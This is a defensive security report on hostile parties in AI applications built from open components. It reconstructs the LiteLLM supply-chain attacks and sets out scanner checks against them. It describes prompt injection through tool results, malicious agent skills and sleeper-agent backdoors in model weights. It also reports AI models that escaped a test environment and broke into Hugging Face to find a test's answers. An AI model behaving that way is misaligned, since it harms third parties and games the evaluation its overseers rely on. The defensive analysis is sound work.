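# Detecting hostile third parties and foreign actors in AI applications built from open components

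## What open-architecture AI applications are and who gets into them

An open-architecture AI application is a program that relies on an AI model, loads components published by outsiders, and connects to outside services through open interfaces. A component is any part the application takes from elsewhere: a software package, a model file, a dataset, a bundle of instructions for an AI agent, a tool, or a service run by another company. Developers work this way because the parts are mostly free and save a lot of work, but it lets a fair number of strangers influence what the program does. This is usually harmless, but sometimes one of those strangers turns out to be hostile or loses an account to someone who is. A security firm then has to notice the change, work out what it did and, if possible, identify who was behind it.

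A component's supply chain is everyone and everything it passes through between its author and the running application. Even a small application has a long supply chain.

### A shop and its assistant

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' messages. The shop's only developer builds one from an agent framework, a model gateway, a downloaded model, two tool servers and a skill.

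The framework connects the other components. LangChain and LangGraph are two open frameworks, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) credits them with making long-running agents easier to build. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The framework sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use one of them (a tool call), and the framework carries out the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model has enough information to write a reply. The basic loop has no step that checks whether a call makes sense. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that if somebody alters a call in transit, the agent executes the altered version.

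The shop uses hosted models from two companies, and the gateway sits between them and the assistant. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway involved in several incidents in 2026, offers a single interface to more than 100 models, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started*. For each request, a gateway checks who is asking, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's secret key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage. It has to read the traffic to do this, so the customer's message, the model's answer and the contents of every tool call pass through it in plain text. A shop can run a gateway on its own server, as this one does, or rent the same service, often called a router, from a stranger.

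The downloaded model is small and sorts incoming messages by topic and urgency before the expensive hosted models process them. It comes from Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. An application can fetch and load it with one line of code that includes the model's name, as the walk-through in *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* shows. The download consists mostly of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. The download carries two separate risks. Some file formats can contain program code that runs when the application loads the model. The weights themselves can also contain planted behaviour (or a model backdoor), a harmful response that someone has trained into them and that appears only under certain inputs.

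The assistant looks things up through tool servers, which are programs that give an agent access to data or actions. The shop has two. One runs on the shop's own machine and reads the order database. The other tracks parcels, and a delivery company runs it on its own systems. Both use the open standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. Under MCP, the application requests the name, plain-language description and expected inputs of each server's tools, then combines them into one list for the model. *MCP-Eco* (2026) points out that a tool server is an ordinary software project except that a language model chooses among its tools by reading the descriptions, so a change of wording can change what the agent does even if the code stays the same. The list can also change while the assistant is running. A server can send a notice when that happens, but only to applications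 that have requested notices, and the standard does not guarantee that every notice arrives.

The last component is a skill for handling refunds. Agent Skills, an open standard that Anthropic originally developed, defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At start-up the agent reads only the skill's name and description. When a customer asks for a refund, it reads and follows the full instructions, running the scripts if needed. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that these scripts run with the user's own privileges, and that skill authors publish without the automatic checks that keep known-vulnerable versions out of older package ecosystems. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises people to stick to sources they trust and to audit any other skill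 thoroughly before using it.

| Part | Who can change it | When the change reaches the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Its maintainers | At the next install or update |
| Gateway on the shop's server | Its maintainers | At the next install or update |
| Downloaded model | The account that published it | At the next download, unless the developer has fixed a version |
| Order-database tool server | Its maintainers | At the next install or update |
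| Parcel-tracking tool server | The delivery company | At once, with no download |
| Refund skill | Its author | When the shop's copy updates |

Each part also depends on other packages, whose maintainers the developer may never have heard of. After attackers published tampered releases of the gateway in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that even people who had never chosen to install it could be affected, because an agent framework or a tool server could have installed it as a dependency.

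### How a component travels

Most of these parts come from registries, public sites where developers download components. npm serves JavaScript packages, and PyPI serves Python packages. *MalSkills* (2026) describes newer registries for skills, such as ClawHub and skills.sh. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of systems such as OpenClaw, an open agent platform, install skills themselves, often with no central review.

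A registry holds finished releases. The source code is usually kept elsewhere, typically on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a release may not match it. In the March incident, LiteLLM's code on GitHub was clean, but two releases on PyPI contained a program for stealing passwords and keys.

A maintainer is a person or account with the right to publish new versions. In practice, the registry checks the account, and a program proves it is acting for that account with a token, a digital key that lets it act as a user or service. Anyone who copies the token can do what the maintainer can do. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them.

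Many projects now build releases with an automated pipeline that takes the source code, tests it, packages it and uploads the result. These pipelines use outside components and often hold upload tokens, which makes them a target for attackers. LiteLLM's developers believe its March security incident began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran inside its pipeline. One remedy is to stop storing upload tokens in the pipeline. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes a way to do this. The package's owner tells npm in advance which pipeline may publish, and the pipeline identifies itself at each release instead of using a stored token.

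The same arrangement automatically produces a provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a release. For npm packages, a set of public services called Sigstore checks the pipeline's identity, issues a short-lived certificate containing the build information, and enters it in a public log that makes later tampering visible. Anyone can then trace the release back to its source. However, npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that a record does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. An intruder who gets into the source code or the pipeline can publish a malicious release with an accurate record. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a compromised package that shipped with a valid one.

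Hostile code often has to contact whoever controls it. A control server is a machine or public web service through which an intruder sends commands to compromised computers, and stolen data may leave by the same route. The March LiteLLM releases sent the data they collected to an address that resembled the company's own. Analysts call such an address an indicator, a concrete trace of an intrusion. Other indicators include a malicious file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the name of an account.

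### Who the hostile parties are

A hostile third party is anyone other than the application's owner and users who turns a component, or the access it gives, against them. A foreign actor is a hostile third party that works from another country or on behalf of another government. A scanner's flag on a file doesn't show where the file's author lives or who pays them, so someone has to infer from other evidence that an actor is foreign, and that inference can be wrong.

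Criminal groups mostly want money, or credentials they can turn into money. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the security firm Snyk attributes the March releases to a group called TeamPCP. Endor Labs, another firm cited in the article, says the group had been using credentials stolen from one project to get into the next. State-directed groups get in by much the same routes. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to poisoned open-source packages.

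A false contributor joins an open-source project under an invented or borrowed identity, does useful work, and waits for the others to hand over publishing rights. This is a method that either a criminal group or a government can use.

Dishonest service operators don't need to break in, because their customers send them the data. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, which are rented gateways. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls into the traffic, and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials that passed through. Any one router is unlikely to be malicious, but using one that is exposes everything the assistant handles.

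Since 2026, the list has had to include AI agents that act without a human's order. In July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. To cover cases like this, "hostile" has to describe conduct without implying a motive.

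### Three questions that people run together

News of an incident tends to blend three questions: whether a component is malicious, whether someone has got into the application, and who it was. Answering one does little to answer the others.

An analyst can find out whether a component is malicious by examining its code, its instructions and its behaviour on an isolated test machine, and the answer holds for everyone who might download that version. Finding out whether someone has got into a particular application requires checking its owner's systems and records. The tampered LiteLLM releases were malicious for everybody, but they did not affect a shop that had stayed on an earlier version or one that ran the company's official container image (a ready-packed copy of the gateway with its dependencies fixed). An intruder with a stolen token can also move through an application whose components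 are all clean.

The question of who did it can stay open after the other two questions have been answered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from July 16, is an example. The company knew that an autonomous agent had come in through a malicious dataset, had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and had verified that its own published packages were clean. It did not know who was responsible. The name became public five days later because OpenAI came forward.

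Attribution is the judgement of who carried out or directed an intrusion, with a stated level of confidence. Analysts seldom start with a name, so they compare indicators and tradecraft (an actor's habitual methods, also called tactics, techniques and procedures) and group incidents that look like one actor's work into an activity cluster. They may later be able to name the actor. Throughout, they have to allow for a false flag, which is evidence that an intruder plants to make the intrusion look like someone else's work.

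### Who does the looking, and from where

Firms such as Snyk and Endor Labs scan the packages in registries, including new releases. They can learn from the registry what a release contains, when it was published and which account published it, but not what it did inside a particular customer's systems.

Endpoint vendors have software on the customer's computers. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* gives a fair idea of what they can see there: which other programs an AI tool starts, whether it opens files that hold passwords or cloud keys, and which outside addresses it contacts. Cloud vendors can see similar activity on rented servers, including which key was used for each action, and can compare activity across many customers. Either kind of vendor could catch the shop's refund skill reading a password file, depending on where the assistant runs, but they couldn't see inside the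 delivery company's tool server.

AI-security specialists focus on prompts, tool calls, skills and model behaviour. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one of them, Zenity Labs, found attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. Much of what these firms want to monitor passes through the gateway, so Red Canary recommends routing all model traffic through one central point and names LiteLLM as a tool for doing this. That is sensible advice, but attackers can also steal data from that central point, which helps explain their interest in gateways.

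The platforms (registries, code hosts, model companies) hold records that outside firms normally lack, such as account logins and uploads, and they choose how much of this to publish. They can also withdraw a component for everybody at once. Victims may bring in an incident-response firm, as LiteLLM did with Mandiant and OpenAI with CrowdStrike, and that firm may read internal records that never become public.

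These views overlap less than one might expect. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5 to 4.0 percent on the threat actors the vendors tracked. The study takes this as a sign that paid feeds add little. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that each firm sees only part of the activity, and that the absence of a report from one firm is weak evidence that nothing happened.

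Most published findings also come from firms that sell security products. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted intrusions from 2009 to 2018, of which commercial vendors wrote 629 and independent research centres 71. They argue that vendors' reports serve largely as marketing, and so favour novel techniques and prominent victims and neglect those who cannot pay, especially civil-society groups. Their data predate the applications discussed here, but Snyk, Endor Labs, Red Canary and Zenity all sell security products and so have the same incentive. Their findings are still worth considering, because another analyst with a copy of a malicious package can take it apart and check the first firm's conclusions. Outsiders have a much harder time checking a vendor's claim that such attacks are surging, or its count of victims among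 its own customers.

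## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a particular system, what they could reach and how they would get in. Security firms draw one up before they start looking for intruders, because nobody can examine every change to every component. It helps an analyst decide which changes to check and which records to keep.

The analyst usually lists the components, marks who can change each one, works out what each component can reach once it runs, and asks who would want that access. The shop's list also needs to include the hosted models, which can request any tool call, and the packages that the shop's chosen components install as dependencies.

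What a component can access depends more on the account it runs under than on its purpose. Suppose the developer runs everything except the hosted models and the delivery company's parcel tracker on one server under one user account. The sorting model only needs to read a message and return a label, but if its file contains program code, that code can also read the order database and the gateway's keys. In the table below, "maintainers" includes anyone who has obtained a maintainer's upload token.

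| Component | Who can change it | What it can reach | Who would want that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework and the packages beneath it | Their maintainers | Everything on the server | Thieves looking for keys |
| Gateway | Its maintainers | Both model companies' keys and all traffic to the models | Thieves, sellers of stolen model access, spies |
| Hosted models | The two model companies | The text they receive, and any tool they can request | Fraudsters posing as customers |
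| Downloaded model, if the file can carry code | The account that published it | Everything on the server | Thieves looking for keys |
| Downloaded model, weights only | The account that published it | The labels on customers' messages | Hardly anyone |
| Order-database tool server | Its maintainers | Names, addresses and order histories, plus the rest of the server | Data thieves, fraudsters, spies |
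| Parcel-tracking tool server | The delivery company | Parcel numbers, and whatever its answers can persuade the model to do | Fraudsters |
| Refund skill | Its author | Refund decisions, and the whole server if it includes scripts | Fraudsters, thieves |

"Everything on the server" appears so often because there is only one user account, and the developer could change that in an afternoon. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, advise testing a downloaded model in an isolated environment before connecting it to a working system. The shop could go further and always run the sorting model under a separate account with no network access, so that any code hidden in the file could reach little data and could not send it elsewhere.

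### Why AI applications raise the stakes

The parcel tracker has a row because the model reads whatever the delivery company's server returns and is also connected to the order database. The server itself has no such connection, so the row would look odd in a threat model for ordinary software. If a parcel's status included an instruction to look up another customer's address, the model might follow it. This is prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's behaviour depends on information it picks up while running as well as on its weights and its developer's prompts.

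*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) proposed treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would not give an attacker. The shop can't follow this rule fully, because an assistant that handles refunds has to be able to make them. But it can cap the refund amount and limit each database query to the customer in the conversation.

Most defences for agents address only part of this problem. Qu and colleagues distinguish untrusted data, such as an email with a hidden instruction, from untrusted tools, such as a skill that secretly copies files. They found that the general-purpose defences they examined mostly deal with untrusted data and assume that tools work as described. Developers can't make that assumption when they build an application from strangers' components.

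Gateways increase the damage an attack could do because they hold the keys to several services in one place. Attackers could probably sell those keys. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers now run AI-driven intrusions cheaply on open models or through illegal resellers of model access. Stolen keys would be an obvious way for those resellers to get access.

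Model files are a third problem, because they are hard to inspect. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, which exploited a file format that can run code when loaded. They add that similar files were still turning up a year later. Updating the software that loads the models doesn't always help. Keras, a machine-learning library, added a safe mode but could still fall back on older, vulnerable code when it opened a file in an older format.

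Planted behaviour is harder to find because there is no code to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. This matters much more to the shop if the model can call tools than if it only sorts messages.

### Routes of entry and the traces they leave

An outsider can get into the supply chain in at least seven ways. Each requires something different of the attacker and leaves a different trace, and the later checks depend on those traces.

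| Route | What the attacker needs | Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a lookalike | A registry account and a plausible name | A new listing, with its contents, publisher and date | Anyone |
| Taking over a maintainer's account | A password or live login session, and often a second factor | A login from an unfamiliar device, sometimes with changed account settings | The registry |
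| Stealing release credentials | An upload token, or a way into the pipeline that uses one | A release that doesn't match the source code, or a pipeline run that no maintainer can explain | Anyone for the first, the project for the second |
| Earning trust as a contributor | Time, competent work and a believable identity | Contributions and messages, including the harmful change | Anyone, if the project is public |
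| Altering a tool after approval | Control of a tool that people already use | A difference between the approved version and the current one | Anyone who kept a copy |
| Abusing a connected application's token | A token copied from the company that holds it | Requests in that company's name, but from a strange address or in unusual numbers | The service that receives them |
| Running a service between application and model | Customers | Altered answers or tool calls, or stolen keys in use elsewhere | Whoever can compare both ends, or the owner of the key |

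A lookalike can have exactly the same name as the component it imitates. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had a genuine dependency of the same name in a separate index, and under one common setting the installer preferred PyPI's copy. A developer checking names would have seen nothing wrong, since only the source of the download differed. Lookalikes also take little enough effort to publish in bulk. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign called ClawHavoc, which planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, many posing as wallet, trading or productivity tools.

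Account takeover and credential theft look much the same from outside because both end in a malicious release under a trusted name. Login records can distinguish them, because a thief with only an upload token never signs in to the website. A registry therefore can't conclude that a release is genuine just because it finds no strange login.

*ASI04*, a draft text on agent supply chains from the security non-profit OWASP, describes an attack of the second kind on Nx, a build tool. The attackers exploited a weak automated workflow on GitHub to publish a malicious version of Nx. It searched developers' machines for AI assistants and prompted them to help find valuable secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

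False contributors leave the longest public trail, but most of it looks harmless because most of the work is real. Getting a harmful change into a project's source code doesn't always take a long time. In another case in *ASI04*, an attacker put a prompt meant to wipe users' systems into the repository for Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an official update. The prompt did not work as intended. Comparing the update with its source would not have exposed the prompt, because it was in both.

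The shop can check whether a tool was altered after approval only if it has an earlier version to compare. For the refund skill, any copy from the day of approval is enough. The parcel tracker's code stays with the delivery company, so the shop sees only the tool descriptions and the answers.

A connected application is an outside service that has permission to act on one of the shop's accounts. Suppose the delivery company also holds a token that lets it read new orders from the shop's web store. Someone who steals that token can read the orders without breaking into the shop, and the store's log will record the delivery company as the visitor.

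The service between the shop and the model company may leave the shop no evidence of an attack. If the service's operator alters a tool call, the shop needs the model company's record of the original to notice. If the operator only copies the traffic, the records will match, and the first sign may be a bill for someone else's use of a stolen key. Some victims don't knowingly choose such a service. In the AgentSmith attack, also described in *ASI04*, a prompt from a shared hub sent an agent's traffic through a proxy.

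### What the published frameworks cover

Published frameworks are most useful after the analyst has a first draft, as a check for anything missing.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. It is maintained by the US non-profit MITRE and modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional intrusions. ATLAS has grown quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for November 2025, while EC-Council, a training body, later counted 170 techniques (apparently including sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has switched to monthly releases and added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

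The ATLAS catalogue is particularly useful for comparing incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes mapping incidents on the OpenClaw agent platform to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers rely on most. But a list of techniques doesn't show how likely attackers are to use each one against a small company. An analyst also needs ATT&CK or something like it, because stealing an upload token is much the same attack whether or not the package involves AI.

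OWASP publishes two ranked lists of risks. The list for applications built on language models, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, treats the model as a component and ranks supply chain fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) treats the model as an actor with tools and memory. Its ten entries include agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse, and agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. The shop needs both lists. But they sort risks by what goes wrong, so a false contributor and a lookalike package both fall under "supply chain", even though they require different checks.

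The rankings also need some care. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the latest ranking and incident data for a quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because defenders work hard on it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but such databases mainly record product flaws, and a hidden instruction in one customer's email may never be recorded. Either way, the incident data is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

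NIST, the US standards agency, comes closer to describing the attacker. In a November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin (2026) sorts attacks by when they occur in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026). In NIST's other relevant draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) adapt the agency's general security framework to AI. This draft is more useful for organising a security programme than for tracing how somebody could get into one assistant.

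A third official document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers agents that break their operator's controls without instruction from the operator or any adversary. "Super intelligence" is the term recent US government documents use for AI. The document therefore doesn't cover a hijacked shop assistant. It seems to cover OpenAI's escaped models from OpenAI's perspective, but for Hugging Face they were still intruders.

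### Choosing which adversaries to plan for

The analyst has to judge who is likely to attack the shop, because none of these frameworks can be used to work that out. A description of what the adversary wants, how long they will wait and whether they mind being discovered is more helpful than a label such as "criminal" or "state". A thief who collects keys may need a malicious release to stay available for only an hour. A spy reading one customer's orders wants to go unnoticed for months, and will avoid anything as conspicuous as the Nx attack.

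Thieves looking for keys rank first for the shop because they don't need to have heard of it. They can publish one malicious package and steal keys from whoever installs it. Fraudsters posing as customers come next, since the assistant can make refunds. A dishonest gateway operator would rank high if the shop rented its gateway, but the shop runs its own.

Threat models are often criticised, with some justification, for concentrating on states and neglecting the criminals whom most organisations are more likely to face. An analyst who forgets the bias in security vendors' reports will prepare for an elaborate operation and may overlook a copied token. Small organisations also can't assume that attackers will find them uninteresting. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous US incidents in which attackers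 used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA found that the methods and weaknesses had not changed, but that attackers could now target more organisations and work faster.

The shop should still keep states on its list. Precautions against criminals' poisoned packages work just as well against a state's. States differ most from criminals when they want one particular victim. They can pay a contributor to spend a year earning trust, or write malicious code that activates only on the target's machines. Other users then have nothing to report, so a victim who relies on their warnings gets none. An online shop can reasonably accept that risk, but a newspaper using the same assistant to answer confidential sources could not, and its analyst would put states at the top of the list.

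## Screening software packages and their releases

An assistant like the shop's can easily depend on hundreds of packages, any of which may change on any day. Security firms run automated scanners over new releases, and their analysts review the ones the scanners flag.

A scanner usually starts with the checks that need the fewest resources. It compares the registry's details about a release with those of earlier releases, then examines the files, and finally installs the package on an isolated machine and records what happens. No single check can prove that a release is malicious. Each also flags some harmless releases, and an attacker who knows about a check can usually evade it, so analysts take a release much more seriously when several checks flag it than when only one does.

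### Six checks on a new release

The scanner can first compare who published the release, and how, with the project's usual practice. If a project's last fifty versions came from its automated pipeline and the next comes from a laptop, the laptop's user may have stolen an upload token. But maintainers also hand projects over, switch from manual uploads to a pipeline, or publish an urgent fix by hand when the pipeline is broken. An attacker can avoid this check by publishing through the pipeline, which requires more access than an upload token gives.

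The next check compares the release with the project's public source code. In May 2026, the TeamPCP group uploaded version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a package for calling the French company Mistral AI's models, to PyPI. LiteLLM pointed out in a security notice that Mistral had never released a version with that number, so there was no genuine release for it to match. Genuine releases often fail this comparison too, because building a package can add or rewrite files. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that genuine LiteLLM releases contained four settings files with a line missing from the public source. A scanner therefore has to allow for the differences that are normal for each project. The check doesn't help if the attacker gets the harmful change into the source code itself, as happened with Amazon's Q coding assistant.

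A new dependency is worth checking because an attacker can put malicious code in a new package and change only one line of the trusted one. Developers often add dependencies, so the scanner also considers how old the new package is and how many other projects use it. Attackers can avoid adding a suspicious dependency by putting the code directly into the release. They can also spread it across several packages. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026) describes Amazon's findings on npm packages linked to North Korea. One package could hold encrypted content, another the code to decrypt it, and a later one the means to run it. A scanner that examines packages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

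Most code in a package does nothing until a program loads it, but some runs sooner. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, and Python processes certain files in its package folder every time it starts. Attackers like both methods because the victim never has to use the package. Many legitimate packages also use them, for example to compile code for the user's machine or to measure which parts of a program its tests cover. An attacker can avoid checks for code that runs early by putting the malicious code in an ordinary file, but it then misses everyone who installs the package and never uses it. The malicious mistralai release worked this way. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, noted that the March attack on LiteLLM used one version that ran code early and another that ran it only when a program loaded the file.

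Scanners also search for text that people can't understand or even see, such as long encoded blocks or characters that editors don't display. Encoded blocks are common in legitimate packages, which use them for images, certificates and compressed JavaScript. They are much more suspicious if the program decodes and runs them. Attackers can also leave the harmful code out of the package and download it later. Wes reports that Amazon found packages whose behaviour depended on outside resources that could change after publication, so the copy in the registry could look clean.

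The last check may reveal that download. The scanner installs the package in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. A package that formats dates has no obvious reason to contact any address, but AI packages often fetch model files, look for updates or send usage statistics, so the shop's components are harder to judge than most. Malicious code can also stay inactive in a sandbox. Wes describes 33 packages, found by Microsoft, that used installation scripts to profile developers' machines and build systems. The packages checked whether they were running in an automated build and were designed to let a server control whether they went further.

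### Provenance records

Provenance records make it easier to check who published a release and where it came from. Without them, a scanner has to rely largely on the source listed in the package's own description. If the shop's developer used these records to accept releases only from a package's usual pipeline, someone who had stolen only an upload token could not get a malicious version into the shop.

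For these records to be useful, maintainers have to publish through a supported build service and stop uploading by hand, even when something is urgent. Developers have to find out which pipeline is the right one for each package and decide what to do when a project moves to a new one. Many packages still have no records, so a developer who refused every package without them would have trouble building anything.

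An intruder who takes over the pipeline also gets a valid record. A less obvious gap arises when the pipeline fetches the code it builds from a different repository, because the record may identify only the repository that holds the pipeline. An attacker who can change where the pipeline looks for code may then get a valid record for a malicious release.

### Waiting before adopting a new version

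A simpler precaution is to let other people try new releases first. The developer pins every package to an exact version and moves to a new one only after it has been public for, say, a week. Some installers can enforce a minimum release age.

In *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, Cornelißen (2026) recommends both habits after the October attack on LiteLLM. The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid it. Cornelißen adds that developers should fetch container images by their hash. Many use a label such as "latest", which led to a malicious image during the attack.

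Waiting to install a new release can still help even if everybody does it, because scanning firms examine new releases whether or not a victim has complained. Waiting gives much less protection against code that activates only on one target's machines.

The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive late too. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it yet. The company offers a private registry that provides fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, reports that LiteLLM planned to disclose a vulnerability on October 27, six days after the malicious release, and was already sending a fix to its enterprise customers. A team that used the public packages and waited a week before installing any new release would have spent that week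 with a publicly known flaw.

The developer can make an exception for security fixes, but somebody then has to confirm that a release really is one, because an attacker can also write "urgent security fix" in the release notes.

### How the malicious LiteLLM release came about

After the March 2026 compromise, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated build environments and stricter release checks. Park also lists a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and signed container images among the changes. In October an attacker got past all of these, starting with a key that the company had exposed five months earlier.

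*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account. On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository without noticing that it contained a master key. Staff soon spotted the mistake, overwrote the change and identified the exposed keys to revoke. But they never revoked the master key, so any copy of it still worked after the change was overwritten.

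The key gave access to an experimental platform for coding agents, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had used an unrestricted token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, although a token with narrow permissions and its own service account would have been enough. On October 10 the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token, gaining control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub didn't require a second factor, even for sensitive changes, because it treats this kind of token as having already passed that step.

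According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker then tried to gain more identities by running two short jobs in LiteLLM's build system that night to steal two engineers' tokens. The attacker deleted the jobs' records minutes later.

On October 21 the attacker redirected the release pipeline to a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real one by a hyphen. Jensen and Wang write that the attacker first tried to get the change approved normally. The restrictions on the release repository prevented this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the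 attacker had tokens from two of them.

Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule even if it had not been relaxed. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

The rest of the morning went as follows, according to their account and The Hacker News.

| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
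|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff become aware of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
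| 14:20 | The last malicious images are gone |

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the start-up files, which ran the malicious code whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. One part of the code collected passwords, cloud keys and the model-company keys in the gateway's database. The other looked up a server's address in a file on GitHub every hour, then downloaded and ran code from that server. If the shop had installed this version, it would have had to replace every key on the server, including those for both of its hosted models.

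The number of victims is uncertain. The cloud-security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) refers to tens of thousands of affected users. The download count can't establish how many users were affected. Park notes that it includes copies fetched by mirror sites and automated build systems, and one company's build system can download the same package many times in an hour. But a single download may also have gone into an image that ran on many machines.

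Wiz's other finding is better evidence of actual harm. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials, probably to run AI services at the victims' expense. The credentials still worked well enough to be worth testing. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote on October 26.

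LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was wrong. On October 21 the company believed that the GitHub tokens had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet, and Cornelißen and Park reported this as unconfirmed. Two days later Jensen and Wang replaced it with the master key explanation. An analyst who had used the first explanation to compare this attack with others would have been looking for the wrong method.

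### Which alarms could have gone off

The attacker controlled LiteLLM's genuine repositories and pipeline, which is about the worst case for a scanner. Even so, several of the checks could have raised an alarm.

| Check | Result for LiteLLM 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Publisher and method | No alarm, because the usual pipeline published it |
| Match with public source | Alarm: one added build setting and three added files |
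| New dependency | Probably no alarm, because the malicious code was in the package itself |
| Code at installation or start-up | Alarm: two files that Python processes whenever it starts |
| Hidden text | Alarm: a compressed and encoded block that the program unpacks and runs |
| Network contact in a sandbox | Probably an alarm: encrypted data sent to a newly registered domain |
| Provenance record | No alarm |

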